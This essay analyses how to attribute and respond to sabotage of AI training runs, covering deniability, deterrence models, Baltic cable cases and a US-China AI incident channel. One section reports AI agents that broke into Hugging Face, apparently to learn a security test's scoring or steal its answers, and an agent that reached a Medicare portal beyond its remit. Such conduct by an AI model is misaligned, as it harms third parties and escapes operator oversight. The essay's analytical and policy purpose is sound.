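| The act was deliberate, and one state almost certainly did it | Very little plausibly, though it can refuse to admit its role | Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014 |

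The classic definition of plausible deniability covers only who was responsible for an operation. In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones in which outsiders would see no American responsibility and which the government could plausibly disclaim if they were discovered. Cormac and Aldrich found records showing that British officials in the 1960s used a finer distinction. In an "untraceable" operation, at best nobody would suspect Britain and at worst nobody could prove its involvement. In a "deniable" one, there might be arguable evidence against Britain, but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

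Deniability can protect a whole state from other states, or only a leader from blame at home. Cormac and Aldrich cite the scholar Gregory Treverton, who wrote that early American covert action was meant to let the government, or failing that the president, deny involvement. Many technical traces can expose a state's involvement, but perhaps only a handful of people know what its leader approved. An investigator may therefore prove that a foreign intelligence service damaged a training run and never learn whether its government knew.

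### Why states deny what everyone suspects

Cormac and Aldrich call an operation implausibly deniable if the sponsor's role is apparent but the sponsor won't acknowledge it. In the 1980s, for instance, President Reagan hinted openly at American help for the Afghan resistance while the operation remained officially secret. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, draw a related distinction between certainty, which is how sure the victim is of the attacker's identity, and deniability, which is whether the attacker has political room to refuse responsibility. An attacker can keep that room even when there is little doubt who was responsible.

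A state that refuses to admit an operation gives the other side an excuse to do less in response. During the Cold War, the superpowers sometimes kept up a shared pretence about each other's operations because an open admission would have created pressure to retaliate. Cormac and Aldrich think silence also helped in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria and neither government wanted a crisis. A denial can also delay an alliance such as NATO, whose members have to agree before they act.

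States also have legal and reputational reasons to deny what they did. In an interview with the Cato Institute, the political scientist Michael Poznansky discussed the "hypocrisy costs" of repeatedly violating the principle that states shouldn't intervene in each other's affairs. A state that claims to uphold this principle may prefer an unconvincing denial to admitting that it broke it. The research institute IGCC cites two earlier denials: Moscow's after the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, and Pyongyang's after South Korea accused it of torpedoing a warship in 2010.

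A denial is therefore weak evidence of innocence. If innocent states deny an accusation 99% of the time and guilty ones 95% of the time, a denial lowers the odds of guilt by only about 4%. Silence may be equally weak evidence. Britain and the CIA have a policy of neither confirming nor denying such operations, partly because if a government denied every false accusation, its silence would amount to a confession.

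Deniability may still reduce the punishment. Sukin and Hedgecock asked US military cadets how they would respond to various attacks (735 took part, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts*). The cadets were more likely to favour escalation after a deniable attack, but they chose less intense retaliation than after an undeniable one. The deniable attacks used cyber operations or proxies, so the cadets may have been reacting partly to those methods. Cadets answering a survey also don't face the pressures that a government does.

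A state that routinely denies its covert actions can be blamed for things it didn't do. Cormac and Aldrich describe how rumours in Iraq blamed the CIA for flying in suicide bombers and paying looters to steal hospital equipment. A state known for unacknowledged sabotage could likewise be blamed for a rival's defective GPUs, and others would struggle to tell its truthful denial from its false ones.

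### When no person gave the order

In 2026 investigators also had to consider AI agents as suspects. These systems carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Separately, OpenAI learned only in August that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. If anyone had asked about the portal in July, the company could have sincerely but wrongly denied involvement.

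Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had unusually rich evidence of the agents' actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Accounts of the motive still differ. Bloch writes in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* that the models wanted to steal the answers to a security test. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scoring worked.

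Whether the attack was deliberate depends on what "deliberate" means. The agents were working towards a goal, unlike a chip that returns a wrong number. But no published account suggests that a person at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face. If a deliberate act requires human intent, this was an accident, though possibly a negligent one. Criminal law has long distinguished people who intend a harm from those who knowingly risk it or carelessly fail to prevent it, and the same distinction applies to people who run AI agents.

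Repeated damage to a training cluster is normally good evidence of sabotage, but it is weaker evidence if an AI agent caused it, since the agent may still be carrying out the same task. If a damaging change came from an agent's account, the investigator needs to know what instructions the agent had, who set its permissions and whether an outsider had manipulated it. Without records of this, a misunderstood task and a hostile instruction could look identical.

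The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army, even when they exceed their instructions, and for private parties acting under its direction or control. A government would therefore probably be responsible if its army's AI agent sabotaged a foreign training run without an order. If a private company's agent did so, the company's government would normally be responsible only if it had directed or controlled the operation, or later adopted it as its own. It might separately be at fault for knowingly allowing attacks from its territory. These rules predate AI agents, and lawyers have not settled how they apply when software chooses the target.

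*Honing Cyber Attribution* had already identified gaps in international law on attacks that states delegate to hackers outside government. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that a sponsor can say a proxy acted against its wishes, and they note scholars' concern that armed forces will use AI to shift blame in a similar way. A government could admit that its AI agent caused the damage but deny that anyone intended it. Investigators could test that claim against the agent's instructions and logs, but the government making the claim would hold them. OpenAI published a technical report on its own incident, but a secret military programme is much less likely to do so.

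### Whether AI will make attribution impossible

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a critique of MAIM, that advanced AI could prevent attribution altogether. They expect it to imitate other countries' coding styles, communications and ways of operating. They also foresee attacks by AI systems whose command structures are so complex and distributed that attribution would be "genuinely impossible, not just difficult". Their example is an autonomous swarm with no clear operator, which would leave the victim with nobody to punish.

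Imitation seriously threatens technical evidence. The Olympic forgers made a header that contradicted the rest of the file, and an AI system could check for such contradictions before an attack. If an AI system carried out the attack, investigators would also lose some of the human slips they have relied on, such as a break in activity at lunchtime in Shanghai or a personal photo album. Imitation does less to other evidence. Even if an attacker copied North Korean code perfectly, investigators could still ask how the attacker knew about last week's change to a company's private software, and any intercepted conversation would still exist.

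A swarm of agents is a less convincing example of an attack that can't be attributed. Several hundred agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI identified them as its own within nine days of the start of the intrusion. Large numbers of agents need a lot of computing power, so some company or government probably has records of who used it. But in this case OpenAI had those records and chose to investigate and tell people. If an attacker ran a freely available model on hijacked machines, there might be no operator with such records to ask.

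Investigators may lose even more if an attack's sophistication stops helping them identify the attacker. They could rule out most suspects for Stuxnet and fast16 because so few organisations had the necessary expertise. If AI gives that expertise to many more people, a sophisticated attack will no longer point to a handful of governments, even if nobody plants false clues.

AI also helps investigators. Bloch reports that Hugging Face detected its intruders with AI-assisted monitoring, which connected thousands of signals that staff would otherwise have missed among routine activity. When the company tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its queries because they resembled requests for help with hacking, so it had to switch to an openly available model on its own computers. A developer who plans to use AI in an investigation should test beforehand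 whether the model will examine malicious code.

Zero Day describes an AI-assisted analysis of fast16 that revealed what the code did but not who wrote it. AI can read obscure code much faster than people can, but it can't recover orders that were never recorded or get testimony from witnesses who won't talk.

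## How a victim should respond while the cause is uncertain

The victim of a suspicious failure usually has to act before the investigation is complete, because a saboteur may still have access to the run. Some responses make sense on a slight suspicion and others only with near-certainty, depending on how much harm they would do if the suspicion is wrong and how much they would help if it is right.

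### How much confidence each response needs

Suppose, with invented figures, that halting a run for a security audit costs 5 days of training whatever caused the failure, and saves 40 days if there is a saboteur. If the probability of sabotage is p, the audit pays on average when

40p > 5

or when p is above 12.5%. If the audit would catch the saboteur only half the time, the average saving falls to 20 days and the threshold rises to 25%.

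Retaliation against a foreign state needs much more confidence. Suppose it does 5 units of good if the state is guilty and 50 units of harm if it is innocent. If q is the probability that this state is guilty, retaliation pays when

5q > 50(1 − q)

or when q is above 91%.

The 91% threshold for retaliation applies to the probability that a particular state committed sabotage, not the probability that sabotage occurred. In the earlier example, three independent clues raised the probability of sabotage to 89%. If investigators are also 70% sure that a particular state was responsible, given that there was sabotage, the probability that the state is guilty is 0.89 × 0.70, or 62%. Retaliating at 62% would do about 16 units of harm on average. Even if investigators were certain which state would have done it, retaliation wouldn't be justified, because 89% is also below the threshold.

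| Response | Cost and benefit (invented) | Confidence needed | When the example reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs and set the suspect machine aside | Costs an hour; saves 5 days of investigation if there was sabotage | 0.8% that it was sabotage | After one clue (2%) |
| Halt the run and audit it | Costs 5 days; saves 40 if there is a saboteur | 12.5% that it was sabotage | After two clues (29%) |
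| Retaliate against a state | Does 5 units of good if right and 50 of harm if wrong | 91% that this state did it | Not after three clues (62%) |

The last column assumes the earlier base rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000, even the audit isn't worth its cost after three clues. Without a measured base rate, a victim can't calculate exactly when to halt a run. The order of the responses is more dependable because it is based on their costs.

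Timing is another reason to take cautious steps first, because an audit loses value with every day of delay, while a government can usually retaliate months later. Britain took 32 months to blame Russia for the attack on the Pyeongchang Olympics. Since the thresholds are based on averages, a government that could start a war by mistake should probably require more than 91%.

### What the two errors cost

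A victim who mistakes sabotage for an accident gives the saboteur more time. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) says that while Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. The malware kept working for more than a year. An intruder in a training cluster could use a similar delay to copy the model or gain access to other systems.

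The opposite error, investigating every failure as possible sabotage, wastes time. Llama 3's training run stopped unexpectedly about eight times a day, so an operator who ordered a five-day audit after every stop would have almost no time left to train.

Unfounded suspicion can also turn staff against each other. The engineers trying to repair a run have the most access to it, and those who expect to be accused have a reason to hide honest mistakes. If they do, more ordinary failures will involve concealment, which will make concealment weaker evidence of sabotage in future investigations. Suspicion can also outlast an attack, as it did among the Iranian engineers who distrusted their equipment after Stuxnet.

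A wrong judgement can be dangerous between states. In 1998 the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq when it discovered that hackers had taken data from military networks, apparently from Abu Dhabi. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues contrast this with a false alarm in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russians seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the supposed attackers to test its defences.

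A state could also attack because of a mistake about its rival's AI work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a government that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular datacentre, and that risks nuclear escalation if it fires missiles at the site. They think this is most likely if frontier projects become so secure that covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer work, which would leave missiles as the only threat.

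### Measures that help whatever the cause

Some measures don't need a threshold of suspicion because their benefits during ordinary failures are enough to justify them. Better logs shorten the search for a software bug or an intruder. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in either case. If an operator saves every 30 minutes, each interruption destroys 15 minutes of work on average, so eight interruptions a day waste two hours. Saving every 10 minutes would cut this to 40 minutes, though the extra saving also takes time.

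Recovering from sabotage also requires old checkpoints that somebody has verified, because the most recent ones may contain the damage. Engineers can verify a checkpoint by rerunning a few steps from it on separate machines with a trusted copy of the code. If tampering began 20 days before anyone noticed, an operator who keeps only a week of checkpoints has no clean copy to return to, while one who has kept a checkpoint from each day loses about 20 days of training.

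The ability to return to an earlier checkpoint is also one of the main arguments that sabotage can't stop an AI project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that tampering with a model can at most undo some progress, since its developers can return to the last good version. It adds that the American and Chinese sides in two tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. MIRI concedes that this is a small sample. It is also weak evidence, because the outcome of such an exercise depends on what the players and organisers assume about sabotage. The argument about checkpoints is stronger, but only for operators who can tell which checkpoints are clean.

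With spare machines, an operator can take suspect hardware out of service without stopping the run, and can leave it untouched until somebody has examined its firmware. The main drawback is having to buy expensive hardware that is often idle.

With staged access, new staff and AI agents start with few permissions, and a code change runs on a small part of the cluster before it reaches the rest. This limits the damage a saboteur can do and catches many honest mistakes. It also slows urgent repairs, so operators need an emergency procedure for bypassing these limits. They should record every use of that procedure, because a saboteur could exploit it too.

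### How doubt about the attacker weakens deterrence

A government's threats can discourage sabotage only if potential saboteurs expect to be punished. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the victim can't be sure who attacked. It has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all the evidence about what happened, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. One possible signal is that everything looks normal.

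The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can see an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong attacker (a misidentification). Mistaking sabotage for a hardware fault is a detection failure.

The defender uses Bayes' rule to work out who is guilty. For a given signal, the probability that attacker i is responsible is

bᵢ = aᵢπᵢ / (a₀π₀ + a₁π₁ + … + aₙπₙ)

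Here aᵢ is the probability, before the signal, that attacker i has attacked, and a₀ is the probability that nobody has. The probability of seeing this signal is πᵢ if attacker i was responsible and π₀ if nobody was. The defender gains y from punishing a guilty attacker and y − 1 from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates when

bᵢ > 1 − y

This is the same rule as in the retaliation example. There, a correct strike was worth 5 and a wrong one −50, a difference of 55. Dividing both values by 55 converts them to the model's units, so y is 1/11 and the threshold is 10/11, or 91%.

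A potential attacker goes ahead if its gain exceeds the extra punishment it expects from attacking. If it has a 10% chance of being punished when it doesn't attack and a 40% chance when it does, only the 30-point difference deters it. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence even when they lead to more retaliation.

The model's central result is that one aggressive attacker makes the others harder to blame. Suppose states A and B attack equally often, and a signal is three times as likely after an attack by B. If there are no false alarms, the signal makes B's guilt 75% likely, so a defender with a 70% threshold would retaliate. If A starts attacking three times as often, the same signal makes B's guilt only 50% likely, and B escapes punishment. B can therefore attack more often with less risk of retaliation, even though its methods and the quality of the evidence haven't changed.

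Baliga and colleagues describe Russia's use of North Korean internet addresses for the Olympics attack, and Russian hackers' use of Iranian tools in the Middle East. North Korea and Iran were already suspects because of their earlier attacks. Uncertainty about who is responsible can also protect the obvious suspect. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers stole Army helicopter specifications and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter. The hackers used internet addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate because it could not be certain who they were.

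### When better detection backfires

A defender that detects more attacks without learning who carried them out can have weaker deterrence. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Each attacker has a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack, and there are no false alarms. The table gives the probability of each signal after an attack.

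| Attack | Iran notices nothing | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Israel, with the old detection system | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| By Israel, with the improved system | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| By Saudi Arabia, with either system | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old system, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Signal 1 makes it 76% likely that Israel attacked, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and signal 2 can only mean that Saudi Arabia did. Both countries therefore hold back when they have little to gain.

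The improved system detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones produce signal 2. Iran can no longer be sure that signal 2 means Saudi Arabia attacked, so it stops retaliating after that signal. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks produce signal 1, which lowers the probability that Israel is guilty after that signal to 62%. Iran therefore stops retaliating after signal 1 too, and Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity. The overall chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%.

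Detecting sabotage benefits an AI developer because it can then remove the intruder and restore a clean checkpoint, whereas the defender in the deterrence model can only retaliate. Monitoring that detects tampering deters attackers more if the developer also keeps records that identify who was responsible. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, so replay tests that expose faulty GPUs also help.

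Seeking certainty can also backfire. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in only a quarter of its attacks. When the code is absent, other suspicious signals become less convincing, because a real North Korean attack might have contained it. North Korea's probability of attacking therefore rises from 25% to 33%.

Governments might avoid some of these problems by committing to a policy in advance. In the model this always reduces attacks, though the best policy can mean retaliating less after ambiguous signals. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either a clear or an ambiguous signal. With a commitment, it does best to retaliate 75% of the time after a clear signal and never after an ambiguous one. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a policy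 article by the same researchers, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin is clear and showing restraint when it isn't.

These results depend on a simple model of conflict in which attackers know how good the defender's evidence is and nobody strikes back after retaliation. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that real states both attack and defend, so a mistaken response could draw in several countries. The conflict could also end with that first mistaken response if the state it hits can't tell who was responsible.

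### The Baltic Sea cables

European governments have faced a similar problem since October 2023, when the anchor of the Newnew Polar Bear, a Hong Kong-registered container ship, damaged a gas pipeline and telecommunications cables in the Baltic Sea. Chinese authorities later called the damage an accident during a storm. Several more breaks followed, many involving ships sailing to or from Russian ports.

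Cable breaks are common, so one break is weak evidence of sabotage. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that roughly 150 to 200 faults occur worldwide each year. It attributes 70–80% to accidental human activity, mainly fishing and anchoring. A cluster of breaks in one sea is more suspicious, but Russia's growing use of old, badly maintained tankers to avoid sanctions would also make accidents there more common.

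Officials disagreed about what caused the cable breaks. After two cables failed in November 2024, the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that nobody believed it was an accident. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that American and European intelligence officials were inclined to blame inexperienced crews on poorly maintained ships. Swedish prosecutors investigating another break in January 2025 released the suspected ship, the Vezhen, after concluding that bad weather, defective equipment and poor seamanship had caused the damage.

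Two Finnish court cases show that the answer depends heavily on details. On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor for at least 90 km, damaging a power cable and four telecommunications cables. The crew told the coast guard that the anchors were secure, and faults on four of the five cables were reported only after that, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*. Repairs cost at least €60 million and the power link was out of service for six months, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal de apelación de Finlandia ordena reabrir el juicio* (2026).

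Prosecutors did not allege that the officers had damaged the cables on purpose. They argued that the officers should have noticed the ship's sudden loss of speed, which the defence blamed on an engine problem. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court found that the mechanism securing the anchor had failed, and ruled that it had no jurisdiction. The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025) adds that the ship's voyage recorder wasn't working and that its manager had allegedly told the captain to destroy communications. These details are suspicious, but a company that had only been careless might also want to hide it.

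On 27 August 2026, a Finnish appeals court revived the case against the Eagle S officers over cable breaks. It held that the episode stopped being a maritime accident once the coast guard had told the crew to raise the anchor. The ruling settled who could try the officers, but not whether they were guilty. The three men have since left Finland (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

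The cargo ship Fitburg damaged two telecommunications cables on 31 December 2025. In its case, by contrast, the district court convicted the captain and boatswain of aggravated sabotage on 5 November 2026. The captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). Both men denied wrongdoing and can still appeal.

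Unlike the anchor mechanism on the Eagle S, the lock on the Fitburg's anchor worked. The court found that someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters, and investigators found drag marks leading towards the maritime boundary. The boatswain also helped keep the ship dragging its anchor for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact, according to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*. A crew that hadn't known its anchor was down would presumably have raised it once contacted.

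Even this verdict leaves most of the question of responsibility open, including whether the Russian government ordered the damage. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered anyone to lower the anchor or that the boatswain had helped to do it. The court convicted and imprisoned the two men because they knew the anchor was dragging and let the ship continue.

Governments acted to protect the cables before these verdicts. In January 2025 NATO began a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry, using warships, aircraft and naval drones. Patrols make sense whether the threat is sabotage or bad seamanship, because they may deter a saboteur and can warn a careless crew. The patrols did not prevent the Fitburg incident, but the Finnish authorities found the ship while it was still dragging its anchor and seized it.

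The order to raise an anchor was also useful before anyone knew the cause, because it limited the damage and tested whether the crew would comply. A company could similarly tell an engineer to undo a suspicious change. An honest engineer will normally comply, so secretly restoring the change would be strong evidence of intent. Investigators at sea have a big advantage, though, because they can usually identify the ship that was above a cable when it broke, while it is harder to tell who logged in to a shared account.

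### Whether to disclose a suspected attack

A company that suspects sabotage can keep quiet, tell a few others in confidence or make an announcement. Silence avoids embarrassment and lets investigators watch an intruder without being noticed. But other companies then won't know to check for the same attack. If ten developers each find one odd change and tell nobody, each may reasonably dismiss it as a mistake, although ten similar changes would be hard to explain that way.

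Disclosing an incident can also alert someone who has the missing records. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The timing doesn't prove that the disclosure led to the discovery, but a company can't check its records against an incident it hasn't heard about.

How confident a company needs to be depends on what it plans to say. Sharing file hashes and network addresses privately with other developers carries little risk, so a modest suspicion is enough. Announcing sabotage publicly requires more confidence, because it could alarm investors and show the attacker what the company has found. Naming a foreign government requires the most evidence, because it may put pressure on the company's own government to retaliate. A sensible company would therefore share the hashes and addresses early, ask its government for help,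 and avoid naming anyone until the evidence is much stronger.

The law sometimes requires a company to disclose an incident. American securities rules, for example, give listed companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. These rules don't cover many privately owned AI developers, and a company that attributes a failure to a bad chip has no cybersecurity incident to report. Such rules can give a company a reason not to investigate too closely. Requiring companies to report serious unexplained disruptions in confidence, without having to allege an attack, would weaken that incentive but also produce many reports of ordinary faults.

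### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which differ mainly in terminology. The American statement refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one refers to AI.

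In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The announcement left out most of what would make the channel useful. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that it gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the governments would share. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as proposed, so it seems to have been agreed but not yet operating at that point.

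Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with harm that AI systems cause. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sabotage of a training run is an attack on an AI project and often involves no AI, so it might not qualify unless the governments agree to include it.

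Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Without such reports, a government might not know that a run had been disrupted, and so couldn't ask about it. It also couldn't answer a foreign inquiry reliably, since it might not know what its companies' agents had done.

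If the channel does cover sabotage, the victim would learn very little from a simple denial through it. Using the earlier figures for denials, the probability of guilt would fall only from 62% to 61%. A denial with records that the victim can check would be much more informative. If, again using invented figures, innocent states provide such records half the time and guilty states 5% of the time, receiving them would lower the probability of guilt from 62% to 14%.

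An inquiry might also lead the other government to discover that one of its agencies had acted without permission, or that a company's AI agent was still attacking foreign systems. It could then stop the attack without having to admit anything in public. Even if it found nothing, the exchange would give both sides more time to decide on a response.

Baliga and colleagues point out that a suspect will send only messages that reduce its own risk of punishment, but that a defender can sometimes benefit from asking it about other suspects. If China were innocent of an attack that looked Chinese, it would have a strong interest in showing that a third country or a criminal group was responsible. It would have the same interest in blaming someone else if it were guilty, so the United States would need to verify any evidence China offered.

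Asking a rival about an incident reveals that a run has failed and that the victim has noticed something. The victim could reveal less by giving the time of the intrusion and the network addresses involved without describing the damage to the model. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government will probably stop making inquiries if it expects its rival to exploit every one.

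## Whether sabotage can work as a deliberate signal

A government may sabotage a rival's training run to delay it, or to warn that more attacks will follow unless the project stops. These aims conflict because a warning works only if the victim recognises the sabotage, and a victim who recognises it will start looking for the intruder. The attacker then loses some of the cover that made the operation attractive.

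Sabotage can also change a rival's behaviour without sending a message. Fast16 may have led engineers to give up on a sound design, but only if they trusted its false results. Sabotage meant as a warning, however, fails unless the victim notices it.

### What the victim has to work out

Sabotage works as a warning only if the victim concludes that somebody caused the failure on purpose, identifies who did it, understands what the attacker wants, and believes that the attacks will end if it complies. The first two conditions are hard to meet, and the last two raise separate problems.

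When sabotage stops a training run, the developer has to guess what the attacker wants unless the attacker says so. The attacker might want the developer to abandon the project, slow down, or let foreign inspectors in. The attack might also be revenge for something unrelated, such as a trade restriction.

A saboteur's promise to stop is hard to verify because ordinary failures continue after the sabotage ends. Suppose a saboteur has raised a developer's interruption rate by 10% and offers to stop if the developer drops one project. The developer agrees, but its other runs still stop about eight times a day. Even if those failures occurred at random, the developer would need nearly three months of records to tell that the rate had fallen. Until then, it couldn't know whether the saboteur had kept its word and would have little reason to make a second concession.

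### Why a signal has to cost something

A costly signal is believable because a party without the claimed resolve or ability would not or could not send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs by paying for something, such as a troop mobilisation, before they know how the rival will respond.

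Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival's compliance is worth 10 to a government determined to stop an AI project, and 2 to one that is only mildly concerned. If a warning costs 5 to send, only the determined government gains by sending it, so the rival can infer determination from the warning. More generally, a sunk cost c distinguishes the two governments if

V(mild) < c < V(determined)

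where V is the value each places on compliance. A warning that costs 1 tells the rival nothing, because both governments would be willing to send it.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that the result about bluffing is puzzling, since its reasoning doesn't seem to apply in every real crisis.

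Covert sabotage works poorly with both methods. Citizens can't punish a leader for abandoning a threat they never heard about. The attacker may well spend heavily, but spending only persuades a victim who can see it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) say in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that Stuxnet took several years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. While the Iranians were blaming faulty parts and their own engineers, they couldn't learn anything about American or Israeli resolve from that expense.

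### Secret operations as messages

Some secret operations seem to have carried messages. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that secret acts can be informative, contrary to the common view. They cite President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as a case in which a leader used covert action to convey intentions. Their main case studies are the Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War.

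O'Rourke's (2017) review of their article, in *Article Review 76*, sets out the three reasons they give for believing such messages. The sponsor spends resources that it can't recover. It also accepts some risk that the other side will escalate. Finally, if the operation would be unpopular at home, it shows a foreign rival that the leader is willing to take a political risk that domestic opponents would avoid.

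O'Rourke finds the argument persuasive overall but points out that open intervention usually involves more of all three, so a rival could take secrecy as a sign of weakness. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that if a leader has no realistic way of acting openly, the rival will compare the secret operation with doing nothing. O'Rourke isn't sure how many cases this covers. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, and found that in most of the covert cases American leaders could have invaded but didn't think the stakes justified sending troops.

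She also asks how the target can tell that a covert operation is meant as a signal, since states have many other reasons for secrecy. This seems the most serious difficulty for sabotage of AI training. In Angola and Afghanistan, each superpower's forces or clients were fighting people whom the other had armed, so neither could mistake the operation for an accident. The secrecy mainly affected what the public knew. But a developer whose training run has stopped may not realise that anyone interfered. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's theory therefore supports the idea that sabotage can work as a signal when it is hidden from the public but obvious to the victim, and gives that idea much less support when the sabotage is hidden from the victim too.

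Even a target that recognises sabotage as a signal may learn little from it. O'Rourke notes that the case studies sometimes feel circular, because a covert intervention mainly shows that the state was willing to intervene covertly. Similarly, a damaged training run might show that a rival is willing to damage training runs covertly, but not that it would bomb a datacentre.

### Threats that disarm themselves

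An attacker could avoid the ambiguity by telling the victim what it can do, but the victim could then prevent the attack. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Most military plans lose some value when an enemy learns of them. Japan, for example, couldn't have threatened the United States with its planned attack on Pearl Harbor, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet. Cyber operations are an extreme case, since they depend on weaknesses that the victim could fix. A threat detailed enough to be convincing usually gives the victim enough information to remove the weakness, but the victim can't distinguish a vague threat from a bluff.

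Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the North Vietnamese could learn of the bombing of Cambodia without being able to stop it. Stuxnet, by contrast, became largely useless once its targets knew how it worked, and software companies patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

Gartzke and Lindsay allow some exceptions. A state with a reputation for skilful hacking may deter others in a general way, or at least make them paranoid. An attacker may also have compromised hardware in a way that the victim can't quickly undo. This second exception could apply to AI developers. They can close a compromised account in minutes, but checking the firmware of tens of thousands of GPUs would take much longer, and the threat would last until they finished.

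The history of secret weapons suggests that revealing a capability is sometimes worthwhile. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States secretly became good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. A spy ring told the Soviets, who developed countermeasures, and the Americans took years to recover part of what they had lost. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The method of interception was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist the expensive changes needed to defeat it. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival may struggle to counter it.

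A government can also try to show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting Soviet intelligence see that the technology worked while feeding it misleading details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) likewise thinks governments can often disclose an ability while protecting the technical data behind it.

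Demonstrating sabotage without revealing the method would probably be harder with a training run than with radar. A radar operator who fails to see an aircraft has very little to study afterwards, but a developer whose run has failed has the machines, the code and the checkpoints. If the developer keeps good records and can replay the computation exactly, it may learn a great deal about the method from a demonstration.

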